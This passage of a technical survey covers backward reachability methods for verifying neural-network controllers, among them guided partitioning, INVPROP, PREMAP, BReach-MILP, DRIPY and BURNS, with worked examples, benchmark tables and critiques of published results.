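
Splitting the interval in half solves the problem. Over [−0.8, 0.1], the positive side of the neuron's input range is longer, so CROWN uses −x as the lower line and the next state is at least −2x. This rules out all states below −0.5. Over [0.1, 1], the neuron is off and the bounds are exact. Together, the halves give [−0.5, 1].

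### Choosing where to split

Many of the pieces in a uniform partition make no difference to the result. Rober, Katz and colleagues therefore developed guided partitioning for HyBReach-LP:

1. Sample states from the backreachable box, simulate one run from each, and draw a box Q around those that reach the target.
2. Take the piece farthest from Q and cut it in two. If it contains sampled states that reach the target, place the cut so that they all end up on one side.
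3. Stop splitting any piece from which the linear constraints show that the target is out of reach.
4. Repeat until the number of pieces reaches a chosen limit or no piece is worth splitting.

Splitting inside Q doesn't help, because the final box has to contain Q however good the bounds are. The samples only decide where to cut, so the result remains a guaranteed outer approximation. On the double integrator, guided partitioning took 2 seconds to reach the lowest error the method allows, while uniform partitioning had not reached it after 5 seconds with 144 pieces.

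The difference is much larger in six dimensions. Rober, Katz and colleagues modelled a quadrotor as three double integrators, one for each direction in space. Its controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Uniform partitioning needed 15,625 pieces to prove that the quadrotor avoids an obstacle.

| Configuration | Run time (s) |
|---|---|
| Uniform partitioning | 3,796 |
| with disciplined parametric programming | 2,064 |
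| with SkipLP as well | 1,365 |
| Guided partitioning with both | 28 |

The two software improvements together cut the time by a factor of 2.8, and guided partitioning cut it by a further factor of 49. The first backward set again lay inside the obstacle, so one step was enough for the proof.

Neither kind of partitioning reduces the error below the floor described in the previous section, because neither tightens the bounds for the later steps. In *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) tried rotated rectangles as a better shape and still found a floor.

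They solve this by splitting the target set as well. Each part of the target has its own, smaller backward set at every step, so the bounds for the later steps also apply to smaller boxes. Splitting only the target works badly because its parts can still have large backreachable sets. In the running example, even the single point 1.5 has the backreachable set [−1, 2], since the control input can vary by 3.

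The hybrid method, HyBReach-LP+, splits both sets. It solves more linear programs for a given number of pieces per step, but it needs fewer pieces. Averaged over five targets on the double integrator, its error was almost ten times lower than that of either strategy alone for the same computation time. With the target in four parts, splitting the backreachable sets more finely reduced the error only to a new minimum. Splitting the target into more parts reduced it further, and no limit to this improvement appeared in the tests.

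### INVPROP: using the target to bound hidden neurons

CROWN derives the range of each hidden neuron from the input region alone. Backward analysis only concerns inputs whose output lands in the target, and a neuron's range may be much smaller over those inputs. INVPROP, which Suhas Kotha, Christopher Brix and colleagues introduced in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, tightens the bounds on every layer by taking the target into account.

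One could find each range with a linear program that includes the target as a constraint, but this would take two programs per neuron, repeated many times. INVPROP uses the dual problem instead, which turns the constraint into a penalty. Let z(x) be the quantity to bound, either a state coordinate or a neuron's input. For any nonnegative multipliers γ, one for each facet of the target, every state that moves into the target satisfies

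z(x) ≥ z(x) + γ · (H F(x) − h)

because the added term is zero or negative. The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole region is therefore a valid lower bound on z for these states. CROWN can bound that minimum from below, since the expression is just the output of a slightly larger network. INVPROP then uses gradient ascent to find the multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines that give the highest bound. Every choice along the way is sound, and the calculation runs on a graphics processor without a linear programming solver.

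In the running example, the neuron's input is x itself, and the useful facet is F(x) ≥ 1. CROWN's upper line over [−1.5, 2.5] gives

x + γ(1 − F(x)) ≥ x + γ(0.5625 − 1.625x)

With γ = 0, the minimum is −1.5, the same bound as without the target constraint. It rises to −0.6 for γ = 0.3 and to 0.346 for γ = 0.615. The neuron must then be on, so a second round can use the exact function, which gives 0.75. DRIP gave the same numbers because the only neuron takes the state directly as input. In a deeper network, INVPROP can also tighten the bounds on neurons whose ranges remain wide over the whole input region.

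The bounds on one layer now depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so a single sweep isn't enough. On the ten-step double integrator, repeated sweeps shrank the hidden neurons' ranges by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the final set by four orders of magnitude. This tightening explains most of the advantage over ReBReach-LP reported in the previous section.

Kotha and colleagues also bounded the quadrotor's position one step before it reaches the obstacle:

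| Method | Volume of the position box | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP, unsplit | 64 | 11.8 |
| ReBReach-LP, 15,625 pieces | 0.064 | 662 |
| INVPROP, unsplit | 0.0000249 | 214 |

The paper reports a 257-fold improvement over the split version, but the volumes in the table differ by a factor of about 2,570. It doesn't compare INVPROP with guided partitioning, which had proved the same manoeuvre safe in 28 seconds, so it shows a speed advantage only over uniform splitting.

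The computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas ordinary forward verification grows linearly. In backward analysis, each additional time step deepens the network by adding another copy of the controller, so ten steps of the double integrator make a network of 21 layers. Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work best with boxes in high dimensions, since describing a rounded set would take too many facets.

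### PREMAP: covering the preimage with polytopes

If a preimage has two separate parts, a single convex set containing both must also include everything between them, however tight the bounds. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a union of polytopes that don't overlap. It divides the input region and derives a polytope for each piece from linear bounds on the network, as DRIP does to obtain D′. Lower bounds on H F(x) give an outer approximation, and upper bounds give an inner one.

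The algorithm then repeatedly splits the piece with the largest gap in volume between the polytope and the true preimage, using samples to estimate the gap. It tries a cut along each input and keeps the one expected to improve the approximation most. It also adjusts the slopes of the relaxation to minimize the volume of the outer set, whereas a standard verifier adjusts them for the worst single point. For inputs with many dimensions, such as images, it splits on whether a hidden neuron is on or off. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid approximation.

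Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested PREMAP on nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks. An exact method took 6,363 seconds on average to compute the preimage and returned 131 polytopes. PREMAP took 1 second to enclose the preimage in a single polytope whose volume was about 4% too large. Its inner approximation took 11 seconds and covered 91% of the volume with 15 polytopes.

They also compared it with an updated version of INVPROP on three controllers trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and fly an aircraft into formation. A volume ratio of 1 means the outer set is exact.

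| Task | Method | Polytopes | Volume ratio | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | INVPROP | 196 | 1.119 | 225 |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 8 | 1.242 | 6 |
| Lunarlander | INVPROP | 221 | 1.378 | 358 |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 90 | 1.247 | 50 |
| Dubinsrejoin | INVPROP | 205 | 1.876 | 361 |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 13 | 1.232 | 9 |

PREMAP was much faster on all three and tighter on two, probably because it selects its splits carefully, while INVPROP's runtime goes to tightening bounds on hidden neurons. On a small parking task with two inputs, INVPROP was faster and slightly tighter.

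All these sets are preimages of the controller alone. For Cartpole, the preimage contains the states in which the network selects a given action, whether or not the pole later falls. To get a backprojection set, the analyst would first have to merge the plant with the controller, so the results don't show how PREMAP's error would grow over several time steps.

### Clipping inside the search

Verifiers that split the input region have since adopted a refinement similar to DRIP's. A bound that fails to prove a property over a whole piece of the region often still proves it on one side of a plane. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) discards that side and shrinks the box around what remains.

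A simple formula gives the new box. If the remaining states satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and the old box is [0, 2] × [0.5, 2], then x₁ is at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ is at most 1 − 0 = 1. The method then updates the ranges of the hidden neurons over the smaller box without rerunning the full bounding procedure. Complete clipping, a version that requires more computation, uses the inequalities to tighten each neuron's range directly through a dual problem, much as INVPROP does.

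On a benchmark of controllers with stability certificates, complete clipping reduced the number of pieces by 96%. The largest gains came on a two-dimensional quadrotor model, where the task was to prove stability over a large set of states. The same verifier without clipping failed to finish within three days. It finished in 58 hours when it shrank the boxes, and in 22 hours with complete clipping. For a still larger set of states, it finished only with complete clipping, which took 29 hours and more than a hundred million pieces.

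## Nonlinear plants: mixed-integer programs and piecewise-linear enclosures

A linear program can only search a region with flat faces, but a nonlinear plant usually produces regions with curved ones. Suppose a robot moves exactly one metre per step, in any direction θ. The positions from which it can reach a given point in one step form a circle around that point, which no system of linear inequalities can describe. This circle is the backreachable set, which does not yet account for the directions the network would choose.

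Rober and colleagues therefore outer-approximate even the backreachable set. They enclose the plant between piecewise-linear bounds and solve mixed-integer programs instead of linear ones. These programs can represent a ReLU network exactly, so the method now approximates the plant instead of the controller.

### Enclosing a curve between straight lines

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) introduced the algorithm that computes these bounds, originally for forward analysis. OVERT first breaks the plant's equations into functions of one variable. For instance, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes a = x², b = log z and c = a + y − b, followed by sin c. Only the square, the logarithm and the sine then need bounds. A product of two variables can't be split this way directly, so OVERT shifts both factors until they are positive and rewrites xy as exp(log x + log y).

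A function's tangents lie above it where it is concave and below it where it is convex, while its chords do the opposite. OVERT uses several tangents and chords, and chooses the breakpoints that minimize the area between the bounds and the curve.

Take sin x between 0 and π/2, with two line segments on each side:

- Above the curve, the tangents at the two ends are y = x and y = 1. They meet at x = 1.
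- Below the curve, two chords meet at a point on it. The area is smallest where the slope of the curve equals the slope of the line joining the two ends. This gives cos x = 2/π, so x ≈ 0.881.

The sine therefore satisfies

min(0.876x, 0.479 + 0.332x) ≤ sin x ≤ min(x, 1)

The widest gap between the curve and either bound is about 0.16, at x = 1. More segments would narrow the gap but make the optimization problem larger. OVERT also raises the upper bound and lowers the lower bound slightly to guard against rounding errors.

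If y stands for sin x, the upper bound is two linear inequalities, y ≤ x and y ≤ 1. The lower bound is harder to express because y only has to lie above one of the two chord lines. Encoding that choice requires a binary variable, so the plant alone leads to a mixed-integer program.

### Encoding a ReLU exactly

A ReLU is an either-or choice too. Let its input z lie between l and h, with l negative and h positive. With one binary variable b, the following constraints describe the output y:

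y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·b, y ≤ z − l(1 − b), b ∈ {0, 1}

If b = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then allows only inputs z ≤ 0. If b = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The solutions are exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU.

If b could take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints would describe the triangle between the ReLU and CROWN's upper line. Solvers typically start from this relaxation, then fix binary variables one at a time to 0 or 1 until the answer is certain. In the worst case, the number of combinations they examine grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

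### BReach-MILP step by step

Rober and colleagues combine the two encodings in an algorithm called BReach-MILP. For a plant with n state variables, one step back works as follows:

1. Run OVERT on the plant over the whole operating region and all admissible control inputs.
2. Find a box around the backreachable set as the LP method does, but with OVERT's bounds in place of the plant. This takes 2n mixed-integer programs.
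3. Run OVERT again over this box. The bounds are tighter on the smaller region, and fewer constraints are needed.
4. Encode the network with binary variables.
5. Solve another 2n programs, now with the network supplying the control input. The resulting box is the outer approximation.
6. Use this box as the target for the next step back.

The enclosure always permits the plant's true next state, so the soundness argument for the LP method carries over.

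Changing the plant in the running example to x⁺ = sin x + u and restricting the state to [0, π/2] shows the size of the error. The controller is still ReLU(x) − 0.5 and the unsafe set is still [1, 2]. The exact backprojection set is [0.790, 1.502]. With the two-segment bounds above and no rounding margin, BReach-MILP finds [0.750, 1.518]. Step 3 makes no difference because the backreachable set is the whole region.

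All of this error comes from the sine. The LP method represents the plant exactly, so its error starts with CROWN's relaxation of the network. Both methods then lose precision by enclosing the result in a box.

The exact encoding restricts BReach-MILP to piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, whereas the LP method also accepts sigmoid and tanh. However, BReach-MILP can model a physical limit such as a top speed by clipping the plant's state. The LP method cannot use clipping because it would make a linear plant nonlinear.

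BReach-MILP is concrete over several steps, unlike HyBReach-LP. In a symbolic mixed-integer program, each further step would add another copy of the plant and the network, with all their binary variables. As a compromise, Rober and colleagues also tried adding a symbolic calculation after every third concrete step. The symbolic boxes were tighter than the concrete ones, but the bounds still became looser at steps further back in time, partly because the true sets became less rectangular.

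### The robot that turned back

Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on a ground robot whose state is its position (p, q). The controller, a network with three hidden layers of 10 neurons, sets the speed v and the heading θ:

p⁺ = p + v cos θ, q⁺ = q + v sin θ

The obstacle is a region around the origin. The robot starts to the left of the obstacle and should drive around it. The network learned from about a million examples of a vector field that avoids the obstacle.

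None of the backward sets over nine steps touched the initial set, so the robot is safe for that long. Unexpectedly, the sets moved steadily to the right, away from both the obstacle and the robot's starting position, whereas for a linear version of the same robot they had stayed close to the obstacle. The controller might therefore be sending robots on the far side of the obstacle back into it.

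Simulation confirmed that sampled states from the first backward set did hit the obstacle. Rober and colleagues traced the fault to their representation of the heading as an angle between 0 and 2π. Both ends of that range mean "drive right". On the far side of the obstacle, the correct heading is just above 0 if the robot is slightly above the horizontal axis, and just below 2π if it is slightly below. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between these positions it must output π, which points left.

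The robot was safe only because the fault was on the side where it doesn't start. If headings ranged from −π to π, the jump would matter on the starting side, where the robot should steer up if it is above the axis and down if it is below. A continuous network would pass through 0 in between, sending the robot right, into the obstacle. Rober and colleagues expect that the backward sets would then have reached the initial set. The linear version avoids the jump because its network outputs the two velocity components instead of an angle.

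Bak and Tran had suspected that a similar jump, in the bearing to the intruder, caused one of the ACAS Xu collisions they found. In both cases the backward search started from the unsafe states and covered states that an engineer might not have thought to test.

### Polyhedral enclosures

Products are computationally demanding in OVERT. For a vehicle whose speed v and heading θ are both state variables, the term v cos θ requires bounds on a cosine, two logarithms and an exponential. Each bound adds its own error and binary variables.

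Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, bound the product directly. They place a grid over the variables and store a lower and an upper value for the product at each grid point. They divide the grid into simplices (triangles in two dimensions). Over each triangle, the product lies between the plane through the three lower values and the plane through the three upper values.

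To enclose v cos θ, the algorithm bounds cos θ with OVERT's tangents and chords, extends the bounds on both factors to a common grid in v and θ, and multiplies them. Sums and differences work the same way. For f − g, the lower bound at each grid point is the lower bound of f minus the upper bound of g. A mixed-integer program can represent the result by selecting one triangle at a time.

The older encoding is more precise because it keeps the relationships between all the intermediate variables. Polyhedral enclosures lose some of that precision, but the resulting programs are easier to solve.

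### DRIPY: refinement without control limits

BReach-MILP needs to know the control limits in order to find the backreachable set. If the limits are loose, the box from step 2 is large and the plant's enclosure over it is poor. Akinwande and colleagues remove this requirement with DRIPY, the nonlinear extension of DRIP. It models the plant as

x⁺ = x + (f(x) + π(x) + ε)·δ

where δ is the length of a time step and ε is a disturbance from a known set. The network's output enters by addition, so the ground robot above, whose controller outputs a speed and an angle, would not fit this form directly.

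DRIPY starts with the whole operating region as its domain. It encloses f over the domain, encodes the network and solves 2n mixed-integer programs to find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. The resulting box becomes the new domain, and DRIPY repeats these steps until the box's volume stops shrinking noticeably or it reaches a maximum number of passes. Unlike DRIP, DRIPY always uses a box, so the number of facets never grows.

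In the sine example, the first pass gives [0.750, 1.518], the same interval as BReach-MILP. The second pass draws new tangents and chords over this shorter interval and gives [0.789, 1.505], which is within 0.003 of the exact set at both ends.

The network encoding is exact whatever the size of the domain, but a smaller domain can speed up the solver because more neurons keep the same sign and need no binary variable. In the previous section, refinement failed because CROWN's bounds over a large region were too loose to remove anything. An exactly encoded network cannot cause this failure, but loose bounds on the plant still could.

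DRIPY can analyze several steps concretely, or symbolically by putting all the steps into one program. A hybrid version runs the concrete analysis first and uses the resulting boxes as the domains for the symbolic analysis.

### The benchmark results

Akinwande and colleagues compared DRIPY with HyBReach-MILP, their name for the earlier method of Rober and colleagues, on three systems:

- TORA, a cart driven by a rotating actuator, has four state variables and a single sine in its equations.
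- Unicycle, a simple car model, has four state variables and the products v cos θ and v sin θ.
- Attitude, a rotating aircraft, has six state variables and many products of two or three of them.

Each system had three controllers of different sizes. All the results are for five symbolic steps back. "One pass" means DRIPY without refinement.

| System and hidden layers | HyBReach-MILP: time (s) | Volume | DRIPY, one pass: time (s) | Volume | DRIPY, refined: time (s) | Volume |
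|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 3 × 50 | 1.1 | 0.144 | 1.6 | 0.167 | 5.2 | 0.042 |
| TORA, 3 × 100 | 1.1 | 0.139 | 2.6 | 0.157 | 5.2 | 0.041 |
| TORA, 3 × 200 | 1.4 | 0.144 | 2.5 | 0.166 | 6.7 | 0.042 |
| Unicycle, 1 × 250 | 5,501 | 1,840 | 61 | 151 | 1,898 | 40 |
| Unicycle, 1 × 500 | 4,981 | 1,700 | 55 | 151 | 125 | 42 |
| Unicycle, 1 × 1,000 | 4,740 | 1,820 | 101 | 151 | 1,611 | 42 |
| Attitude, 3 × 32 | 1,872 | 373,000 | 78 | 25,700 | 1,166 | 125 |
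| Attitude, 3 × 64 | 1,903 | 373,000 | 91 | 25,700 | 1,060 | 125 |
| Attitude, 3 × 128 | 2,257 | 373,000 | 146 | 25,700 | 627 | 125 |

With refinement, DRIPY's sets are about 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's on TORA, over 40 times smaller on Unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller on Attitude.

TORA gives the clearest comparison because every method finished within seconds. HyBReach-MILP was faster than a single pass of DRIPY and produced slightly smaller sets, as expected from its more precise encoding. DRIPY's 3.5-fold advantage therefore comes from refinement. HyBReach-MILP shrinks its domain only once, from the operating region to the backreachable box, while DRIPY could make up to ten passes. Repeated refinement does not require polyhedral enclosures, so HyBReach-MILP could plausibly benefit from it too.

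The other two ratios also reflect unfinished calculations. Each solver call had a limit of 900 seconds, and HyBReach-MILP often reached it. The solver then returns the best bound it has proved so far, which is valid but loose. On Attitude, HyBReach-MILP also had to use a coarser setting for the plant's enclosure because it timed out with DRIPY's setting. Akinwande and colleagues chose HyBReach-MILP's control limits by a parameter search, and looser limits would also make its sets larger.

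HyBReach-MILP's Attitude box fills about 63% of the operating region, so it excludes little of it. The ratios show what each method can achieve in a limited time, which matters to an engineer, but they don't measure how much precision the encodings themselves lose.

Volume also exaggerates differences in high dimensions. A 2,900-fold reduction in volume, spread evenly over six coordinates, makes each side of the box about 3.8 times shorter. The corresponding factor is about 2.5 on Unicycle and about 1.4 on TORA. The paper gives no estimate of the true volumes, so it is unclear how much of DRIPY's boxes consists of safe states.

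In the published Unicycle setup, the operating region allows speeds between −1 and 1, but the car starts at a speed of about 1.5. Unless this is a misprint, backward sets confined to that region cannot show that the car is safe from that start. The mismatch does not affect the comparison of volumes.

### Hybrid zonotopes for nonlinear plants

Both methods above enclose the dangerous states in a box. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* avoids this by extending the algebraic construction for linear plants. One hybrid zonotope again represents the controller's graph. A second encloses the plant's graph, the set of triples (x, u, x⁺) with x⁺ = f(x, u). Linear equations then match x and u across the two sets and restrict x⁺ to the target.

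The paper tests two ways of enclosing a nonlinear function of one variable. The first, special ordered sets (SOS), follows the curve with chords and adds a margin of constant width. The second uses OVERT's bounds, whose width varies along the curve. With 10 breakpoints, both need nine binary generators. OVERT needs more continuous generators than SOS (36 versus 22) and more equations (20 versus 14), but it usually gives the tighter enclosure.

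The algorithm first encloses the plant over the entire operating region. To refine the result, it finds the range of states and control inputs that occur in each backward set, encloses the plant again over that smaller range and recomputes the sets. It needs ranges only for variables that appear in nonlinear terms, and it finds each range by solving two mixed-integer programs. Refinement does not change the number of generators.

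The test system is a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose restoring force includes a cubic term:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.3x₂

x₂⁺ = 0.3x₁ + 0.82x₂ − 0.3x₁³ + 0.3u

A ReLU network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons controls the plant, and the target set is a small square around (1, 1). Only the cubic term in the dynamics needs an enclosure. Refinement made the backprojection sets much tighter, and the sets computed with OVERT were tighter than those computed with SOS. The error five steps back stopped falling after one round of refinement, but each further round added about the same amount of computing time.

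The method also accepts other activations. Leaky ReLU consists of two line segments, so a hybrid zonotope represents it exactly. Sigmoid and tanh are curved and need an enclosure like the plant's. In a second test, the oscillator had a tanh controller with two layers of five neurons, and OVERT used seven breakpoints. By the paper's formula, this takes six binary generators per neuron, whereas a ReLU takes one. The resulting sets contained every sampled state that reaches the target, and again only the first round of refinement helped.

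Both tests have just two state variables, and the paper doesn't compare its sets with those of BReach-MILP. As with linear plants, the representation grew linearly with the number of steps.

### What determines the cost

The number of state variables has a modest direct effect, since each pass solves two programs per coordinate. For the Attitude system, five steps of up to ten passes each require at most 600 programs. The difficulty of each program matters more, and depends on how many binary variables the solver must handle.

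Some of these come from the plant. Sidrane and colleagues point out that their encoding grows at most linearly with the number of state variables, because it splits everything into functions of one variable. The number of grid points in a polyhedral enclosure depends on how many variables occur together in a term. With five grid points per variable, v cos θ needs 25 points, while a term in six variables would need 15,625 unless the analyst can break it into simpler parts.

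The network adds at most one binary variable per hidden neuron, but its size explains little of the difference in runtime between the benchmarks. HyBReach-MILP took 1.4 seconds on TORA with 600 hidden neurons and 1,872 seconds on Attitude with 96. Within each system, quadrupling the neurons less than doubled the time for a single pass of DRIPY. With refinement, the largest of the three Attitude controllers took the least time. On Unicycle, the medium controller took far less time than the other two because DRIPY needed fewer passes.

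Analyzing more steps backward requires a tradeoff between time and precision. A concrete analysis solves programs of about the same size at each step, so its running time grows roughly linearly with the number of steps. A symbolic analysis gives tighter sets, but its programs grow with every step. For the largest TORA controller, five steps involve up to 3,000 neurons.

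## What outer and inner approximations prove, and how inner ones are computed

An outer approximation can prove that a system avoids an obstacle, but proving that it reaches a goal takes an inner approximation. The same bounds on the network or the plant can produce both.

### "Some" and "every"

A relaxation replaces the single next state F(x) with a set S(x) of permitted next states, one of which is always F(x) itself. In the running example, CROWN's bounds over [−1.5, 2.5] permit every next state from 2x − 0.5 to 1.625x + 0.4375. Two sets follow from S:

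- the outer set, { x : *some* y in S(x) lies in T }
- the inner set, { x : *every* y in S(x) lies in T }

If every permitted next state lies in T, the real one does too, so the exact backprojection set P₁(T) contains the inner set. If the real next state lies in T, at least one permitted next state does, so P₁(T) lies within the outer set.

For T = [1, 2], the outer set was [0.346, 1.25]. The inner set requires the lowest permitted next state to be at least 1 and the highest to be at most 2:

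- 2x − 0.5 ≥ 1 gives x ≥ 0.75
- 1.625x + 0.4375 ≤ 2 gives x ≤ 0.962.

This gives [0.75, 0.962], which lies inside the exact set [0.75, 1.25]. The loose upper line that caused the outer set's error at the left end cuts off the right end here. The relaxation leaves two groups of states undecided. Those from 0.346 to 0.75 are in fact safe, and those from 0.962 to 1.25 enter the unsafe set.

An outer set is valid only if the relaxation domain contains every predecessor of the target. An inner set can miss predecessors and still be valid, because missing them only makes it smaller, so the analyst can compute it by relaxing the network over any convenient region. Over [0, 2.5], for instance, the neuron is always on and the inner set is exact.

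### Disturbances

Real plants are also subject to disturbances such as wind. Suppose the next state is F(x) + w, where w can take any value in a known set. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish two backward sets for such systems. The may-reachable set contains the states from which some sequence of disturbances leads into the target after t steps, and the must-reachable set contains the states from which every sequence does. Without disturbances, both equal Pₜ(T).

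If w lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in the running example, the one-step may-reachable set of [1, 2] is [0.7, 1.3] and the must-reachable set is [0.8, 1.2]. The must-reachable set would be empty if the range of w were wider than the target, which has width 1.

Proving avoidance requires an outer approximation of the may-reachable set, and proving arrival requires an inner approximation of the must-reachable set. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, an earlier short paper by the same group, used the "must" definition for both checks, which is wrong for avoidance. For example, the state 0.72 moves to 0.94 without a disturbance, but a disturbance can push it to 1.04, inside the unsafe set. Because 0.72 lies outside the must-reachable set [0.8, 1.2], a check against that set would classify it as safe. The mistake affected only the definition, because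 the paper's optimization problem treated the disturbance as a free variable and so bounded the may-reachable set.

### What each check proves

| Target | Check | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe set | The initial set misses the outer set at every step | The system avoids the unsafe set up to the horizon | There may be a collision, or the bounds may be too loose |
| Unsafe set | A state lies in an inner set | The state is doomed: the system will be in the unsafe set at that step | The state may be safe or unsafe |
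| Goal | The initial set lies within an inner set | The system reaches the goal from every initial state | The system may still reach the goal |
| Goal | A state lies outside the outer set | The system cannot be in the goal at that step | The system may or may not reach the goal |

The second row is useful after a failed safety check. If the initial set overlaps an inner set of the unsafe region, the danger is real, and tighter bounds will not make the check pass. Without disturbances, simulating a few states could show the same thing. With disturbances, each simulation covers only one disturbance sequence, so it can show that a collision is possible but not that it is inevitable.

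The third row is stricter than necessary. Akinwande and colleagues require a single inner set to contain all the initial states, so they all reach the goal at the same step. Suppose the goal is [1, 2] and the system starts in [0.7, 1]. Neither P₁ = [0.75, 1.25] nor P₂ = [0.625, 0.875] contains this whole interval, but their union does, so every initial state reaches the goal within two steps. The system can still leave the goal after reaching it. From 1, it moves to 1.5, inside the goal, and then to 2.5, outside it.

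### A closed-form inner set

For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c and a box-shaped target, Everett and colleagues give a formula for the inner set. As in the outer method, they first compute the backreachable box and use CROWN to bound the network's output over it.

At a given state x, each coordinate of the next state is largest when every control input that increases it is at its upper bound and every input that decreases it is at its lower bound. The opposite choice gives the smallest value. CROWN's bounds are linear in x, so both values are also linear in x. The largest must not exceed the target's upper limit, and the smallest must not fall below its lower limit, which gives 2n linear inequalities for n state variables. Together with the 2n sides of the backreachable box, they describe a polytope inside P₁(T).

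The formula works because the condition concerns every permitted input. All inputs lead into the box exactly when, for each coordinate separately, all inputs keep that coordinate within its limits. An outer set needs only one suitable input, but that input has to work for all the coordinates at once, which is why the outer method needs linear programs. For example, suppose an input u between 0 and 1 moves the system to the point (u, 1 − u), and the target requires both coordinates to be at least 0.8. Either coordinate can reach 0.8, but no single u achieves both.

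Everett and colleagues tighten the inner approximation by splitting the backreachable box into cells and computing a polytope for each. The union of these polytopes is also a valid inner approximation, but their convex hull might not be, because it can include states that lie between the polytopes and don't reach the target.

### Why inner sets can shrink to nothing

Inner sets remain valid over several steps. If every state in L₁ moves into T and every state in L₂ moves into L₁, then every state in L₂ moves into T in two steps. The analyst can therefore use L₁ as the target when computing L₂. In higher dimensions L₁ is usually a union of polytopes, but the formula requires a box. Any replacement box has to fit inside one of the polytopes, because a box drawn around a polytope could contain states that miss T.

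The drawback is that the method also loses the predecessors of any state that L₁ leaves out. In the running example, the second target is [0.75, 0.962], and its backreachable set is [−1.75, 1.462]. Over that interval, CROWN computes

0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.455x + 0.796

The lowest permitted next state is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.75 only if x ≥ 1.25. The highest is 1.455x + 0.296, which is at most 0.962 only if x ≤ 0.457. No state meets both conditions, so the inner set and all inner sets further back are empty. The exact set P₂(T) is [0.625, 0.875].

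Cutting the backreachable set in half solves the problem here. The neuron is off throughout the left half, and no state there qualifies. The bounds on the right half are much tighter and give [0.625, 0.696]. Everett and colleagues warn that a cell's polytope can still be empty after partitioning.

An empty inner set is valid but proves nothing, like an outer set that has grown to cover the whole operating region.

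### BURNS: boxes around sampled states

Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *BURNS*, introduced inner approximations for nonlinear plants. They adapted an idea from image classification, where a verifier looks for the largest region around a picture of a cat in which the network's label stays "cat". In place of the picture, BURNS uses a state that reaches the goal:

1. Sample states from the operating region, simulate each for t steps and pick one that ends in the goal.
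2. Encode t steps of the loop as a mixed-integer program, with OVERT's piecewise-linear bounds for the plant and an exact encoding of the ReLU network.
3. Find the smallest r for which the box of half-width r around the sampled state contains a state that could miss the goal under this encoding.
4. Keep the box with this half-width.
5. Repeat for more samples and take the union of the boxes.

To miss the goal, the final state must be on the wrong side of at least one of the goal's facets. The program uses binary variables to choose the facet.

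In the sine example from the previous section, the exact backprojection set of [1, 2] is [0.790, 1.502]. With the same two-segment bounds, every permitted next state lies in the target for x between 0.800 and 1.500. If the sampled state is 1.15, BURNS finds r = 0.35 and recovers this whole interval. If the sample is 0.9, it finds r = 0.1 and returns only [0.8, 1.0]. A sample at 0.795 gives r = 0 because the loose bounds permit a next state just below 1, even though the system actually reaches the target from there.

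Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a ground robot like the one in the previous section, but with constant speed. They worked back seven steps from a rectangular goal and estimated how much of the true sets the boxes covered.

| Samples per step | Coverage at individual steps | Coverage of the union over all steps | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% to 67% | 59% | 3.1 |
| 15 | 64% to 89% | 88% | 8.5 |
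| 25 | 80% to 96% | 94% | 13.2 |

A further mixed-integer program then checked two possible starting sets by searching each for a state outside all the boxes. If a set contains no such state, the robot reaches the goal from everywhere in it. Each check took less than 0.1 seconds. The first set passed with 15 and 25 samples but failed with 5, although the robot's behaviour was the same each time. The second failed with every number of samples tried, but this doesn't prove that the robot misses the goal from there.

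Like other symbolic programs, this one grows with every step. The seventh step took more than half of the total solving time, and Sidrane and Tumova call this growth the method's main limitation.

### Are the BURNS sets certified?

Akinwande and colleagues write that the sets BURNS computes "are not certified" but only assumed to be correct by construction. But Sidrane and Tumova, who developed BURNS, state a theorem that it produces a valid inner approximation.

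One step of their proof, a lemma that relaxing the plant can only make the backward set smaller, does not hold in general. It holds if every permitted next state must lie in the target, but their definition of the backward set was written for a plant with a single next state and doesn't make this requirement explicit. If it is enough for one permitted next state to lie in the target, relaxing the plant makes the set larger, as with every outer approximation in this report.

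The algorithm is nevertheless sound, and a direct argument shows why. Suppose the system really missed the goal from some state strictly inside the box. The encoding permits every real trajectory, so this state would satisfy the program's constraints with a smaller r. But r was the minimum, so no such state exists. The argument depends on two conditions:

- The solver must have proved that r is the minimum. If it stops early, the analyst has to use its proven lower bound on r.
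- The encoding must cover every trajectory that starts in the box. Sidrane and Tumova choose the region for the encoding from simulations and enlarge it if it turns out to be too small. If a trajectory left the region unnoticed, the program could overlook a state that misses the goal.

"Not certified" is therefore too harsh if both conditions hold. A separate forward analysis of the finished box would still help guard against a badly chosen region.

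### SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN

Akinwande and colleagues search for a large box inside an outer box, such as one that DRIPY computes. They check each candidate with a forward analysis, which encloses all the states that the system can reach from it under any disturbance. If this enclosure lies within the target, every state in the candidate reaches the target. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidate was found, so the search can use samples and guesses. Their three algorithms differ in how they search.

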